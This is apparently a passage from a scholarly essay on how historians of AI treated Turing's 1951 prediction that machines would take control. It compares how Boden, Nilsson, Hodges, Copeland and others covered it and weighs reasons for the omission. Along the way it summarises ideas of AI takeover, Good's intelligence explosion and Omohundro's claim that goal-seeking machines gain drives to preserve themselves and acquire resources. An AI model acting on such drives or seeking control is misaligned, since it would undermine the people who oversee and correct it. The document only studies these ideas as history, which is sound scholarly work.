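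This order brings her closer to the takeover passages than a chapter about the test would. Turing's positive proposals are in his section on learning machines, which Gonçalves estimates is a quarter of the paper. Gonçalves traces the proposals to a dispute with Hartree that began in November 1946, when the *Daily Telegraph* interviewed both men about the computer Turing was designing. Hartree said the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator. Turing thought that in perhaps thirty years people would ask a computer questions as readily as they asked each other.

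Turing answered Hartree's point in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He agreed that people had so far used computers only for jobs they had worked out in detail, and that the intention was to treat the machines "as slaves", but he asked whether it always had to be like that. A machine that could change its own instructions could learn from experience, and its user would no longer fully understand what it was doing.

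In 1947 Turing discussed how to make a machine intelligent, not who would be in charge. But the Heretical Theory talk starts from the same kind of machine and ends by predicting that machines will take control. A historian who treats the 1950 paper as a sketch of future research has most of what she needs to see that Turing was moving toward this prediction, while one who treats it as the source of a test will concentrate on whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person.

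Gonçalves surveys readers' disagreements about how seriously Turing meant the test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it strong enough as a test of thinking and wrote, "I defy anyone to improve upon it". Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, also read it as an experiment but regretted that Turing had not described it more clearly. Blay Whitby thought Turing's paper had inspired research in the early 1950s but the test soon became a distraction, because it measures how people react to a machine. Marvin Minsky called it "a joke, sort of".

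Boden's image of a gauntlet differs from both Dennett's view and Minsky's. Gandy's account is consistent with hers, since he described the paper as "propaganda" meant to persuade people that computers could behave intelligently, and Turing may have enjoyed writing propaganda and still meant all of it. Boden quotes Gandy on the page where her discussion of the test begins, which suggests that she thought his memory relevant to how we should take it. But she could have quoted him because she agreed, or simply because it is a good story. Pages 1351–1356 would show whether she went further and called the test itself a joke.

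### A playful test and a playful prediction

Even if Boden did call it a joke, it would not follow that she or anyone else had shown that Turing was joking about machines taking control. Gandy was remembering one paper, which Turing finished before he gave either of the 1951 talks.

The two ideas are also logically independent. The imitation game is a way of deciding whether to call a machine intelligent. In the Heretical Theory talk, Turing assumes that intelligent machines are possible and works out what they would do. None of his premises depends on whether the machines could pass for a man or a woman in a typed conversation.

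A writer's opinion of Turing's test is a poor guide to their opinion of his prediction that machines would take control. Gonçalves lists Copeland with Dennett among those who defend the test as a definite experiment, yet Copeland called the prediction comic-strip stuff. Minsky thought the test was a joke, but he wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth.

Boden's use of Gandy's story shows at most that she saw something playful in the paper. It is no evidence that she thought Turing was being playful when he said machines would take control. That view could be attributed to her only if she discussed one of the 1951 talks, or at least Turing's remarks about being overtaken.

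### Where Boden discusses the dangers of AI

Boden devotes a chapter of about sixty pages, "Of Bombs and Bombshells" (822–882), to the rows over artificial intelligence. The first part, on AI's military connections, includes three pages on "Star Wars and AI qualms" (832). Star Wars was the popular name for President Reagan's 1983 plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, and critics doubted that anyone could write software reliable enough to run it. Their fear that people would trust a machine too stupid for the job was serious, but it was nearly the reverse of Turing's expectation that machines would be too clever for us.

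Most of the other disputes in the chapter were about AI's failures. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who compared artificial intelligence with alchemy in 1965, argued that its methods could not reproduce human understanding. James Lighthill, a mathematician, reported to a British research council in 1973 that much of the field had not delivered what it promised. Boden also covers Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which alarmed American researchers because Japan might build advanced computers first. If Dreyfus was right, nobody had to worry about machines taking control, so a historian could describe the dispute over AI's failures fairly without mentioning Turing's warning.

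J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who directed military money into computing research, appears in the chapter and had made a prediction similar to Turing's. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) argued that people and computers would soon think better together than either could alone. It conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and predicted that the years of partnership would be the most creative in human history. Boden has four pages on Licklider "as a military man" (828), so she may have had no reason to discuss this prediction. If she does mention it, it would be useful to know whether she connects it with Turing, who had said much the same on the radio nine years earlier.

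Boden would most likely discuss machines surpassing people, if she does at all, in the last chapter, "What Next?" (1444–1452). It has separate sections on what is unpredictable, predictable and promising, and a final one on whether cognitive science had kept the promises of an early manifesto. Her focus is on which scientific problems the field will solve, but the nine-page chapter could still include a paragraph on the consequences that no heading mentions.

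Boden's headings often don't show what a section is about. One subsection, on page 730, is called "The empty chair at the banquet", which doesn't reveal who was missing. Müller complained that readers have to discover the book's structure for themselves, and that Boden sometimes hides it deliberately. He listed ten section headings from her chapter on connectionism and thought only the last might reveal the subject. The contents pages list no section on machines taking over, but this is very weak evidence that she omits the idea. It is not yet clear whether *Mind as Machine* quotes, softens or omits Turing's prediction.

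In her first chapter, Boden warns readers to "Beware of Whig history" (19), which treats the past as a series of steps towards what we now believe. On this principle, she could reasonably have chosen not to single out one sentence of Turing's just because it later came to look important. But the principle would also count against omitting the sentence on the ground that nothing in cognitive science came of it, since a historian who wants to show what Turing thought in 1951 has to include the ideas that led nowhere.

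### What the reviewers objected to

The best-known quarrel over the book was about its treatment of the linguist Noam Chomsky, not Turing. Boden begins her long chapter on linguistics with a section on "Chomsky as Guru" (592). Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, replied that she had cast him as "the demon who almost destroyed the field". Boden answered him and two other reviewers, Paul Thagard and Jerry Feldman, in *Odd man out* (2008). She thought Thagard and Feldman had engaged seriously with the book, but she called Chomsky's piece unscholarly and defamatory, and said it would mislead readers about both her tone and her content.

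Müller's complaints were about the book's coherence. He wanted an overview, a timeline and references to other historians. He also doubted that the idea of computation could unite so many disciplines. He argued that if computation means what Turing's abstract machine does, much of cognitive science has nothing to do with it, and if it means anything mechanical, it applies to everything from cell biology to economics. He did not object that Boden neglected the dangers of intelligent machines, or what Turing said about them.

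Müller's review of the million-word book, finished in September 2007, does not discuss how Boden treated Turing's prediction. That could be because she had covered the subject well enough, but more likely it did not occur to him that a history of cognitive science should include it. In the same review he describes artificial intelligence as a successful branch of engineering, "largely detached from any cognitive ambitions", though he thought these might come back. He was unlikely to have thought the topic silly, since a few years later he and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers about when machines would match human abilities, how soon superintelligence would follow, and whether the result would be good or bad for humanity.

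## Nils Nilsson's The Quest for Artificial Intelligence

Nilsson drew on several earlier histories in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), the last history of the period. He recommends Boden's *Mind as Machine* as a thorough history of cognitive science and calls McCorduck's book excellent. He takes his description of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes as the "patriarch of artificial intelligence" from Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*. Nilsson was well placed to notice if any of these writers had made much of Turing's prediction that machines would take control.

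Nils Nilsson (1933–2019) was an American computer scientist. According to his web page at Stanford University, he spent 23 years at the research institute SRI, where he co-invented A*, a widely used method for finding the best route to a goal. He also co-directed the work on the robot Shakey, and later chaired Stanford's computer science department and was president of the main American AI association. In his preface he calls himself an "insider" who had taken part in the quest for artificial intelligence for fifty years, nearly as long as the field had existed.

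Nilsson put a free version of the book on the web, dated 13 September 2009. The copyright page of the Cambridge University Press edition gives 2010 as the year of first publication, but a catalogue entry in *Nils J. Nilsson* (dusan, 2018) dates both versions to 2009. Their page numbers differ, and those given here are from the web version, which has 707 pages.

### Where the key words appear

| Search term | Main pages | Context |
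|---|---|---|
| Turing | 56–59, 61–66, 123, 158, 381, 646–650 | The universal machine, the 1950 paper, the Turing test, human-level AI |
| Good (I. J.) | 150, 158, 647 | Page 647 has his ultraintelligent machine |
| ultraintelligent | 647 | Good's definition, quoted |
| Butler | 658 | Only in the name of a robot, the "Home Exploring Robotic Butler" |
| Erewhon | none found | |
| take control | none found | Nearest phrases: machines "taking over" (396), "under the control of the machines" (648) |

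These results come from the index (677–707) and from pages 13–26, 52–79, 395–411 and 645–659, which include Nilsson's main account of Turing and his discussion of superhuman machines. The index has no entry for Isaac Asimov or Karel Čapek, though Nilsson discusses both in his first chapter, and it omits Turing's mention on page 647, so the lack of an entry for Samuel Butler is weak evidence that Nilsson left him out. Butler's absence from that chapter, "Dreams and Dreamers", is stronger evidence, because the chapter is about imaginary machines and would be the natural place to discuss *Erewhon*.

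The index lists Turing on three pages outside these ranges. Page 123 is in a section on game-playing programs, page 158 covers the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, and page 381 opens a section of arguments that the mind is not a machine. None is a likely place for a remark about machines taking control. A search of the whole file could still turn up a passing mention, but Nilsson leaves the prediction out of the passages where it belongs. On this evidence, his book omits the prediction, and this is the best documented omission among the general histories.

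### What Nilsson takes from Turing

Nilsson introduces Turing through the abstract computer Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells marked 1 or 0, a head that reads and writes them, and a logic unit that determines the next step. A different logic unit could be designed for every problem, but Turing showed that this was unnecessary, because a description of any special-purpose unit can be written on the tape and one general-purpose unit can then do its job. Nilsson thinks this is why Turing believed computers could imitate human intelligence, since a machine that can do any computational job should be able to do that one too.

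Nilsson calls Turing's 1950 paper the first modern article on mechanising all of human-style intelligence (61), and gives three reasons for its fame, one of which is the imitation game. He quotes Turing's description of the game at length, including the man and the woman, whom many writers leave out. But he is not very attached to the test, and reports that even ELIZA, a "patently unintelligent" program, was alleged to have fooled people into thinking it was human. Near the end of the book he proposes an "employment test" instead, which measures progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably (648).

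Nilsson reproduces all nine of the objections Turing considered (63–64). The second is the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful. The longest extract is from Jefferson, who wanted a machine to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Nilsson leaves out all of Turing's replies. He says that Turing "nicely (in my opinion) handles all of these points", except possibly the one about extrasensory perception, and tells readers to look up the counterarguments.

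This is a reasonable way to save space, but it works badly for the second objection. Turing's remark about Man losing his "commanding position" is in the reply, so Nilsson's account omits it. Nilsson's praise also suggests that Turing had an answer to the fear, but Turing had offered only consolation. Seven months after the paper came out, he had come to share some of the fear and was telling BBC listeners that the danger was real.

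Nilsson's third reason is Turing's suggestion that we should build a program like a child's mind and educate it. He returns to this on page 650 as a strategy that researchers might still follow, and compares it with Marvin Minsky's 1961 advice to give a learning machine a sequence of progressively harder problems. He adds goals from the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Nilsson thinks a machine with all of these abilities could be taught much as we teach people.

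Turing's Heretical Theory talk would have been very useful to Nilsson here, because most of it is about how to teach a machine. In the same talk, Turing says he expects machines to take control once the teaching has worked. Nilsson traces Turing's plan for educating machines up to the present day but does not mention this prediction.

### Takeover as an outsider's objection

Nilsson discusses the fear that machines will take over, but he attributes it to other people. In the first chapter he mentions golems, the artificial servants of Jewish legend, who "were sometimes difficult to control". He also describes Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that gave us the word "robot", but declines to reveal the ending, by which point the robots have killed almost everyone. He then quotes Čapek's protest that machines could never replace people or rebel. Next he discusses Asimov, who was tired of stories about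 destructive robots and gave his own robots laws against harming humans.

The fear comes up again in chapter 24, in a section called "Opinions from Various Onlookers". The most relevant onlooker is Lewis Thomas, an American physician and essayist. In a 1980 column for *The New England Journal of Medicine*, he imagined that computers cleverer than people would "take over and run the place for human betterment", or perhaps later for their own. He found the idea deeply wrong, "maybe even evil". He also implied that he did not really expect it to happen, since otherwise he would have spent all his days protesting.

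Nilsson answers these critics in two places. After discussing Weizenbaum, he says that, apart from antisocial uses such as war, the real danger lies in giving machines tasks before they are competent to do them (395). Later he says that building something with the abilities of the human brain would be a great scientific achievement, "well worth the risk" and not at all "evil" or "hideous" (399). These replies address incompetent machines and whether the project is wicked, but not Thomas's scenario, in which very competent machines end up running things.

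Turing expected roughly what Thomas dreaded, but he took part in the work and did not think it evil. If Nilsson had quoted him in this chapter, it would have been harder to present takeover as a fantasy of people who disliked artificial intelligence, and Nilsson would have had to address separately whether takeover was likely.

### Superhuman machines in the last chapter

Nilsson is more open to the possibility at the end of the book, where he argues that the field should aim for machines able to do most of what humans can do. He traces this aim back to Turing, citing the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that Turing's 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society was apparently the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence. Nilsson adds that Turing made such intelligence an explicit goal in 1950 (646). In the next paragraph he quotes Minsky's 1961 statement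 that we were on the threshold of an era "quite possibly dominated" by intelligent problem-solving machines. Nilsson uses the quotation only to show how ambitious the pioneers were, and doesn't comment on "dominated".

He then says that "some people" have pointed out that human-level intelligence implies superhuman intelligence. The people he names, with the dates of their statements where he gives them, are these:

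- I. J. Good (1965), who expected his ultraintelligent machine to set off an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".
- Jack Schwartz (1987), a mathematician and occasional critic of the field, who thought the first artificial intelligences could lead swiftly to superintelligences able to make plans and act on them at overwhelming speed.
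- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, who predicted a superintelligence by 2030 and called the event a "singularity".
- Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity in 2045 and expected technological progress from then on to be under the machines' control.

Nilsson introduces Good as a "co-worker of Alan Turing", and on the previous page he presents Turing as the first person to discuss human-level machines. He doesn't mention in either place that Turing had said before Good that machines would surpass us, so his account of superhuman machines starts fourteen years too late.

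Good predicted machines that would improve by designing their successors, while Turing's would improve because they do not die and can learn from one another. Good also hoped that the machine might be docile, whereas Turing expected it to take control. A historian of ideas could have made an interesting comparison of these predictions, particularly as the two men had worked together.

Nilsson does not dismiss the subject. He finds some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish" but leaves readers to judge, and he himself expects human-level machines, probably in this century. He asks whether by then we will have a social order that prevents superintelligent machines from "fighting us and each other" (652). He quotes Schwartz again, on dictators with robot armies, on a society that collapses into pure pleasure-seeking, and on the possibility that man will come to seem to himself "little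 more than a primitive animal". The last is very close to Turing's remark on the radio that we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

The most specific warning is from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In Nilsson's summary, a machine designed to pursue goals as effectively as possible will also have drives to preserve itself and acquire resources. Omohundro therefore wanted to build human values into such machines from the beginning. Nilsson thinks the concern is valid but points out that we would first have to agree on what human values are, and that people go to war over disagreements about them. His point is fair, but the lack of agreement makes the danger worse.

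An early reader of the book wanted to know whether academics were interested in the risk of unfriendly AI. *Nils Nilsson's AI History*, the reader's short post on an online forum, correctly notes that Nilsson mentions the Singularity Institute, which was founded to confront "both the opportunity and the risk", without explaining what the risk is. The reader also thought that the book never discusses friendliness, even under another name, but Nilsson does discuss it under another name five pages later, in the passage on Omohundro.

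Nilsson comes closest to Butler on page 655, apparently without knowing it. He expects us to become more and more dependent on smart machines, as we did on cars, and observes that fewer and fewer people understand the new technologies, which already puts us "in the precarious position of having to trust them". In *Erewhon* a similar dependence slowly turns servants into masters. Nilsson turns instead to jobs. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who compares automation to a rising sea that may eventually cover every paid task, but thinks even a small share of the new wealth should let everyone live comfortably. Nilsson calls this an "optimistic note" and then sums up.

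### Whether the subtitle explains the omission

The book's subtitle is *A History of Ideas and Achievements*, and Nilsson says in the preface that he will focus on "the ideas and their realizations". This focus may explain his treatment of Turing's prediction. The prediction had not come true and had led to no program, so a historian interested in how programs work could reasonably pass over it.

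Nilsson included Good's ultraintelligent machine, Vinge's singularity, Omohundro's drives and Thomas's nightmare, all unrealised in 2010, so being unrealised does not explain why he left out Turing's prediction. The preface's preference for ideas over personalities does not explain it either. Nilsson was writing a history of ideas, and the prediction is an idea that readers can follow without knowing anything about Turing's personality.

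Nilsson is also unlikely to have left out Turing's sentence because he was embarrassed that it sounded like science fiction. He complains that a concern for "respectability" stultified some of his colleagues, who retreated to modest tools when they should have been trying to build a mind (399), and he gives about a page to the singularity.

Nilsson's notes suggest that he may simply not have known of Turing's two 1951 talks. For his main account of Turing (69), he cites only the 1936 paper, the 1947 lecture, the 1948 report and the 1950 paper. He cites the lecture from a volume of the *Collected Works* that contains neither talk. For Turing's life and views he relies on Hodges's website and short 1997 book, and Hodges regarded the 1950 paper as essentially the end of Turing's work on the subject. Nilsson does not cite *The Essential Turing* in these notes, although it had been out for five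 years.

Nilsson probably did not know what Turing had said in 1951. He did much of his research from his desk, through Stanford's subscriptions to online journals, and complains in the preface that he still had to visit libraries for books (15). Turing's script for the broadcast and typescripts of the Heretical Theory talk were already free on the web, in the archive at King's College, but nothing in the sources Nilsson was using gave him a reason to look for them.

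## Why the passages were left out or played down

Nilsson may not have known what Turing said in 1951, but Hodges, Copeland and Jones had all read at least one of the talks, so an explanation that fits Nilsson may not fit them. In the table, which lists thirteen accounts by ten authors, "Open" means that nobody has yet reported a search of the full text.

| Date | Account | Author's position | Turing texts used | Treatment of the takeover passages | Who gets credit for the takeover idea |
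|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Sara Turing, *Alan M. Turing* | His mother | Heretical Theory talk, in full; May 1951 broadcast, by title | Quotation | Turing |
| 1979, 2004 | McCorduck, *Machines Who Think* | Writer who interviewed the field's founders | 1950 paper; others unknown | Open | Unnamed people, in her web answers |
| 1983 | Hodges, *Alan Turing: The Enigma* | Mathematician and biographer | Turing's papers, including the May 1951 broadcast | Open | Open |
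| 1993 | Crevier, *AI* | Engineering professor | Unknown | Open | Open |
| 1995 | Hodges, *Alan Turing* | As above | 1950 paper; radio talks in half a sentence | Omission | Nobody |
| 1997 | Dyson, *Darwin Among the Machines* | Writer outside the field | Unknown | Open | Butler and Barricelli, in the excerpts |
| 1999 | Copeland, *Machine Intelligence 15* | Philosopher and editor | Both talks, in full | Quotation; softening open | Turing |
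| 2004 | Copeland, *The Essential Turing* | As above | Both talks, in full | Quotation and softening | Turing |
| 2004 | Jones, article on the BBC series | Open University lecturer | May 1951 broadcast | Omission | Nobody |
| 2006 | Leavitt, *The Man Who Knew Too Much* | Novelist | Unknown | Open | Open |
| 2006 | Boden, *Mind as Machine* | Cognitive scientist | 1936 and 1950 papers, probably the 1948 report | Open | Open |
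| About 2008 | Hodges, web page on the Turing test | As above | 1950 paper; both talks by link | Omission | Transhumanists and Bostrom |
| 2010 | Nilsson, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* | AI researcher | 1936 and 1950 papers, 1947 lecture, 1948 report | Omission | Good, Schwartz, Vinge and Kurzweil |

Only seven of the thirteen verdicts are settled, and they cover five authors, so searching McCorduck's or Dyson's book could contradict some of what follows. So far, the two people who quote the prediction, Sara Turing and Copeland, do so by printing whole talks. Copeland's 2004 introduction is the only commentary in the table known to mention it.

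### Whether the talks were too hard to find

Difficulty finding the talks does not seem to be the main reason the passages were left out or played down. A journal printed the Heretical Theory talk in 1996, and both talks were in one paperback by 2004, yet three of the four omissions date from 2004 or later. The comparison is lopsided, though, because it is still unclear how three of the five accounts from before 1996 treated the prediction.

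The explanation has some support from Turing scholars. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, argues that most writing on the Turing test pays little attention to history, perhaps partly because important texts were published so irregularly. His examples are the 1948 report and three new sources that Copeland published in 1999. One of those three, the Heretical Theory talk, had already appeared in Sara Turing's memoir forty years earlier. But the publisher of the memoir's 2012 edition describes it as "unavailable for many years", so an author in the 1980s or 1990s could reasonably have missed it.

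A better test is to compare the Heretical Theory talk with Turing's 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which was also unpublished in his lifetime. The earliest printing of the lecture that Nilsson cites is in a 1986 book, 27 years after Sara Turing printed the talk. Yet Nilsson used the lecture and not the talk. The lecture was in the *Collected Works*, and John McCarthy, who had proposed the Dartmouth meeting, had drawn attention to it.

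No researcher of McCarthy's standing seems to have recommended the 1951 talks in the same way. Copeland was the scholar best placed to do so, but he had called the end of the Heretical Theory talk "comic-strip stuff". If the older books turn out to omit the prediction, the scarcity of the talks probably excuses some of them, but by 2010 the talks were easy to get.

### The fame of the 1950 paper

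The 1950 paper was easier to find than the talks and received more attention. Editors reprinted it at least four times between 1956 and 1990, including in *Computers and Thought* (1963), before the May 1951 broadcast was in print. *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of two conference volumes containing 27 papers, says that the University of Sussex held a colloquium in 1990 to celebrate the paper's fortieth anniversary.

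The same year, the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner agreed to fund a contest based on the imitation game, with a grand prize of $100,000 for the first computer whose answers nobody could tell from a person's. Marvin Minsky hated the contest, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes his plea that Loebner "revoke his stupid prize" and spare everyone the annual publicity. Minsky and McCarthy had also helped to make Turing's paper famous, but according to Gonçalves, they took his proposal as a definition of the goal of artificial intelligence and never thought of running the test.

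Minsky also wrote in a 1967 textbook that Turing's replies to his critics were "a satisfactory refutation of many such objections". A student who believed him could easily have assumed that Turing had also shown the fear of thinking machines to be unfounded.

Reprinting explains why everyone knew the paper, but not why people who also knew the talks ignored how they end. An editor with both texts would have been right to choose the paper, which has 28 pages of argument, whereas the prediction is the last paragraph of a short talk. But if reprinting had drawn attention away from the talks, writers who read beyond the reprinted paper should have been more likely to include the prediction, and the table does not show this. Nilsson used four of Turing's texts and Hodges had been through Turing's papers, yet both left the prediction out of accounts that we can check.

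The paper's fame probably contributed instead by convincing those who had read the talks that there was nothing new in them. Hodges thought the paper was essentially the end of Turing's investigation, and Jones agreed that the broadcast mostly repeated it. On his website, *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Hodges advises readers to treat the paper as the successor to the 1947 talk and the 1948 report, which they can consult for more technical detail. This is good advice, but it directs readers to Turing's work from before 1950 and not to his work from 1951. Only this version of the crowding-out theory rests on what the authors themselves wrote about the talks.

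### Whether people took Turing to be joking

People had been unsure how seriously to take Turing since at least 1949. Jefferson gave his lecture against thinking machines on 9 June that year, and *The Times* reported it the next day. Turing then told a reporter that the Manchester computer was "only a foretaste of what is to come". He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and eventually compete on equal terms. Jefferson had demanded a sonnet, but Turing thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would be a better judge of a machine's sonnet.

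Two weeks later the *British Medical Journal* published the lecture with an editorial that repeated Turing's remark about the sonnet and added, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". Gonçalves, whose study of Turing's irony is the main source for these reactions, treats this comment as the model for much later ones. But the comment was only about the sonnet remark. Turing's claim in the same interview that machines would compete with us in every field does not read like a joke.

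Others took Turing seriously. On 14 June *The Times* printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, who urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He wrote that even materialists would need to guard themselves against the possible hostility of the machines, as the people in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* had. The letter connected Turing with *Erewhon* and dangerous machines about two years before Turing made the connection himself. Turing already knew the book. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens, and she thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

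The dispute with Hartree was also serious. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, one of the issues was whether talk of thinking machines belonged to a fashion for decrying human reason that "leads straight to Nazism".

The best evidence that Turing was joking comes from his friends. Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle, but this isn't evidence of how he delivered either talk.

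Denis Williams, a mathematician who knew Turing at King's College, Cambridge, said that Turing liked to work out absurd projects in mock-serious detail, such as a scheme for faking prehistoric cave paintings, and that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". He also said that it was essential to Turing, in intellectual matters as in others, that everything should ring true. If Williams is right, we cannot judge from a passage's tone whether Turing meant it, and have to look at the argument. In the last paragraph of the Heretical Theory talk, Turing argues from premises to a conclusion, which suggests that he was not just joking.

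Proudfoot (2015) gives the fullest version of the theory that Turing was joking. In *Mocking AI Panic*, she says that he followed Butler in making fun of the fear of machines out of control, and describes his attitude as "gentle mockery". She allows that he was partly serious, since he seemed almost to welcome the humbling of the human race. This is a reasonable reading of the broadcast's tone, but it fits less well with the ending, where Turing declines to offer his listeners any comfort.

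A 2018 blog post, Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and presents Turing as a satirist of optimists and pessimists alike. Its main evidence is his citation of Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, which it takes as a signal of irony. It says he then "added" the remark about the pig and the rat, but the citation is in the Heretical Theory talk and the remark is in the broadcast. The post also reports that Turing called the danger "remote" but leaves out "not astronomically remote" and his statement that it could give us anxiety. Even without these mistakes, the inference would be weak, because people often cite satires to make serious points.

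If historians had taken the passages as jokes, we would expect them to mention the passages and make light of them. In the table only Copeland does this, and he complains that the vision has become hackneyed without saying that Turing was joking. Judging from what they wrote, Jones and Hodges seem to have left the passages out for other reasons. The joke theory helps explain commentary since 2010 more than it does the earlier histories.

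### Gonçalves's argument

Gonçalves thinks Turing was ironic but had a serious point. He argues that Turing's humour led most interpreters either to caricature him as a Frankenstein or to play down his vision as polite fun, and that hardly anyone examined the argument itself. He compares Turing with the philosopher David Hume, who used irony to state ideas that his contemporaries found strange and shocking.

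His main evidence is that Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951. The first example is the 1947 lecture, where Turing divided the people who would work with a computer into masters, who plan its programs, and servants, who feed it with cards. He said the machine would in time "take over the functions both of masters and of servants". He expected the masters to resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish", and called this reaction a very real danger. The other examples are the 1948 report, the interview in *The Times*, the 1950 paper and the two talks.

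Turing discussed machines rivalling people over five years, in a lecture to mathematicians, an official report, a newspaper, a philosophy journal and on the radio, which is strong evidence that he was serious and not joking. It is weaker evidence that he was serious about machines taking control. In 1947 he described machines taking over jobs, and the danger he saw was that experts would obstruct them. By May 1951 he saw the machines themselves as the danger, and in the Heretical Theory talk they end up in charge. Turing seems to have developed his argument over these years more than he repeated it. That makes the talks more interesting, and it counts against Hodges and Jones, who thought that he had little to add after 1950.

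Gonçalves is less convincing about whom Turing had in mind. He thinks the humbling lesson was mainly for intellectuals in powerful positions, whose work machines would make mechanical, and that Turing hoped machines would help spread power more evenly. Turing certainly enjoyed teasing intellectuals, but in the broadcast he said that we should feel humbled "as a species". When he predicts at the end of the other talk that machines will take control, he does not mention ordinary people sharing that control. Gonçalves takes Turing seriously, but he turns this prediction into a hope for democracy.

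His complaint that historians responded with caricature and polite amusement also covers only part of the problem. It fits parts of Hodges and Copeland, but Jones and Nilsson did not mention the passages at all.

### Histories built around achievements or Dartmouth

Many histories of artificial intelligence start with the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 and follow the programs that came out of it. Turing's forecast does not fit easily into that story, because he made it in Manchester and died before the meeting. *An introduction to the history of AI*, the opening essay of a collection by historians and other scholars, lists two "origin myths" of the field, one in which the Dartmouth meeting invented it and one in which Turing did so in 1950. Turing's talks of 1951 have no obvious place in either account, because they came too early to belong to a field that began at Dartmouth and too late to be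 the origin of one that began in 1950.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* shows how a definition can exclude Turing. If artificial intelligence means nuts-and-bolts engineering, his philosophical discussion would not exactly count. The entry replies that he did engineering too. He wrote a chess program before there was a computer to run it, and worked through its instructions himself. This is a good defence of Turing as a founder of the field, but it rests on a program he wrote, so it gives no reason to include his prediction.

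If this explanation is right, histories of programs should leave the prediction out, and biographies, editions and broader histories should include it. Nilsson's omission fits this pattern, but the omissions by Hodges and Jones do not, since neither was writing a history of programs. McCorduck's book does not really belong among the histories of programs either. She wrote that the field did not begin as a search for solutions to practical problems, and she liked to think of it as "the scientific apotheosis of a veritable cultural tradition" (page 29). A history of that kind could easily include Butler and Turing's use of him, so if a search shows that she left the prediction out, the plan of her book would not explain the omission well.

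A history of achievements can also include forecasts, as Nilsson's does. He excerpts a 1973 forecasting study at the start of his last chapter, and he quotes Herbert Simon's 1957 statement that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. The bigger problem was where topics were placed. Nilsson's main discussion of Turing ends on page 64, and he takes up superhuman machines on page 647. An author who covers Turing in the early history of AI and takeover in a later discussion of its consequences has to remember one while writing about the other to connect them.

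Jon Agar noticed something similar in *The Government Machine* (2003), a history of computing and the British state. In a footnote, Gonçalves credits him with seeing that Turing made the computer a threat to the "masters" of the civil service. Agar was interested in who gives orders and who follows them, so Turing's remarks about masters and servants were directly relevant. It is worth checking whether he also quotes the takeover passages.

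### Whether insiders were protecting the field

Artificial intelligence had powerful critics and depended on public money, so people who worked in the field had a motive not to mention that Turing, one of its founders, expected machines to take control. They also wrote much of the field's history. *An introduction to the history of AI* says that "reflective practitioners" offered some of the earliest accounts. Nilsson calls himself an insider, and Publishers Weekly describes Crevier as an entrepreneur in the field.

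But a motive for suppressing the prediction is not evidence that any author acted on it. Showing that would require something like a letter, a deleted passage in a draft, or a remark in an interview, and nobody has produced one for any author in the table. The closest evidence is McCorduck's 2015 list of passing extremes of opinion, which shows what she thought of the fear that machines would take control, but not why she wrote what she did about Turing in 1979. What she wrote then has not yet been established.

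An example from Turing's own lifetime shows what direct evidence would look like. Max Newman, who had brought him to Manchester, regretted the row of June 1949 and wrote to the *British Medical Journal* to calm it. He suggested that the first question was whether machines could imitate anything we would call thought, and that mathematics was the most promising place to start. Newman's wife described the letter as an attempt to "clear things up".

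Three years earlier, Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, had told readers of *The Times* that the new machines would not replace thought but would increase the need for it. Turing was working for him at the time. Insiders did therefore play down Turing's views in public, but they did so in the 1940s to protect particular computers and laboratories. This does not show that historians did the same decades later.

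The table offers little support for the theory that insiders left the prediction out to protect the field's good name. Nilsson was the only insider among the authors with settled verdicts. Hodges and Jones left the prediction out too, though they had no research programme in artificial intelligence to defend. Nilsson also printed Jack Schwartz's warning about dictators with robot armies, an odd choice for someone trying to protect the field's reputation.

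A more plausible version is that insiders feared looking foolish more than looking dangerous. After critics had spent years complaining about broken promises, a prediction that machines would rule us might have seemed like another boast. This explanation would best fit Crevier, who wrote about the gap between promises and results, but it needs evidence as much as the other version does. McCorduck's interview transcripts are one place to look, since historians have already begun to find other stories in them.

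### Credit given to other people

This explanation fits the table best, at least on the surface. Wherever an author is known to discuss machines taking over without quoting Turing, the author credits the idea to someone else or to nobody in particular. Hodges credits transhumanists, Dyson credits Butler and Barricelli, McCorduck credits "some people", and Nilsson credits Good and three later writers.

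I. J. Good is the most important of these rivals. His 1965 paper is easier to quote than Turing's talk because it explains in two sentences how one ultraintelligent machine would lead to still better ones, so an author who wants only one quotation on the subject will naturally prefer Good's.

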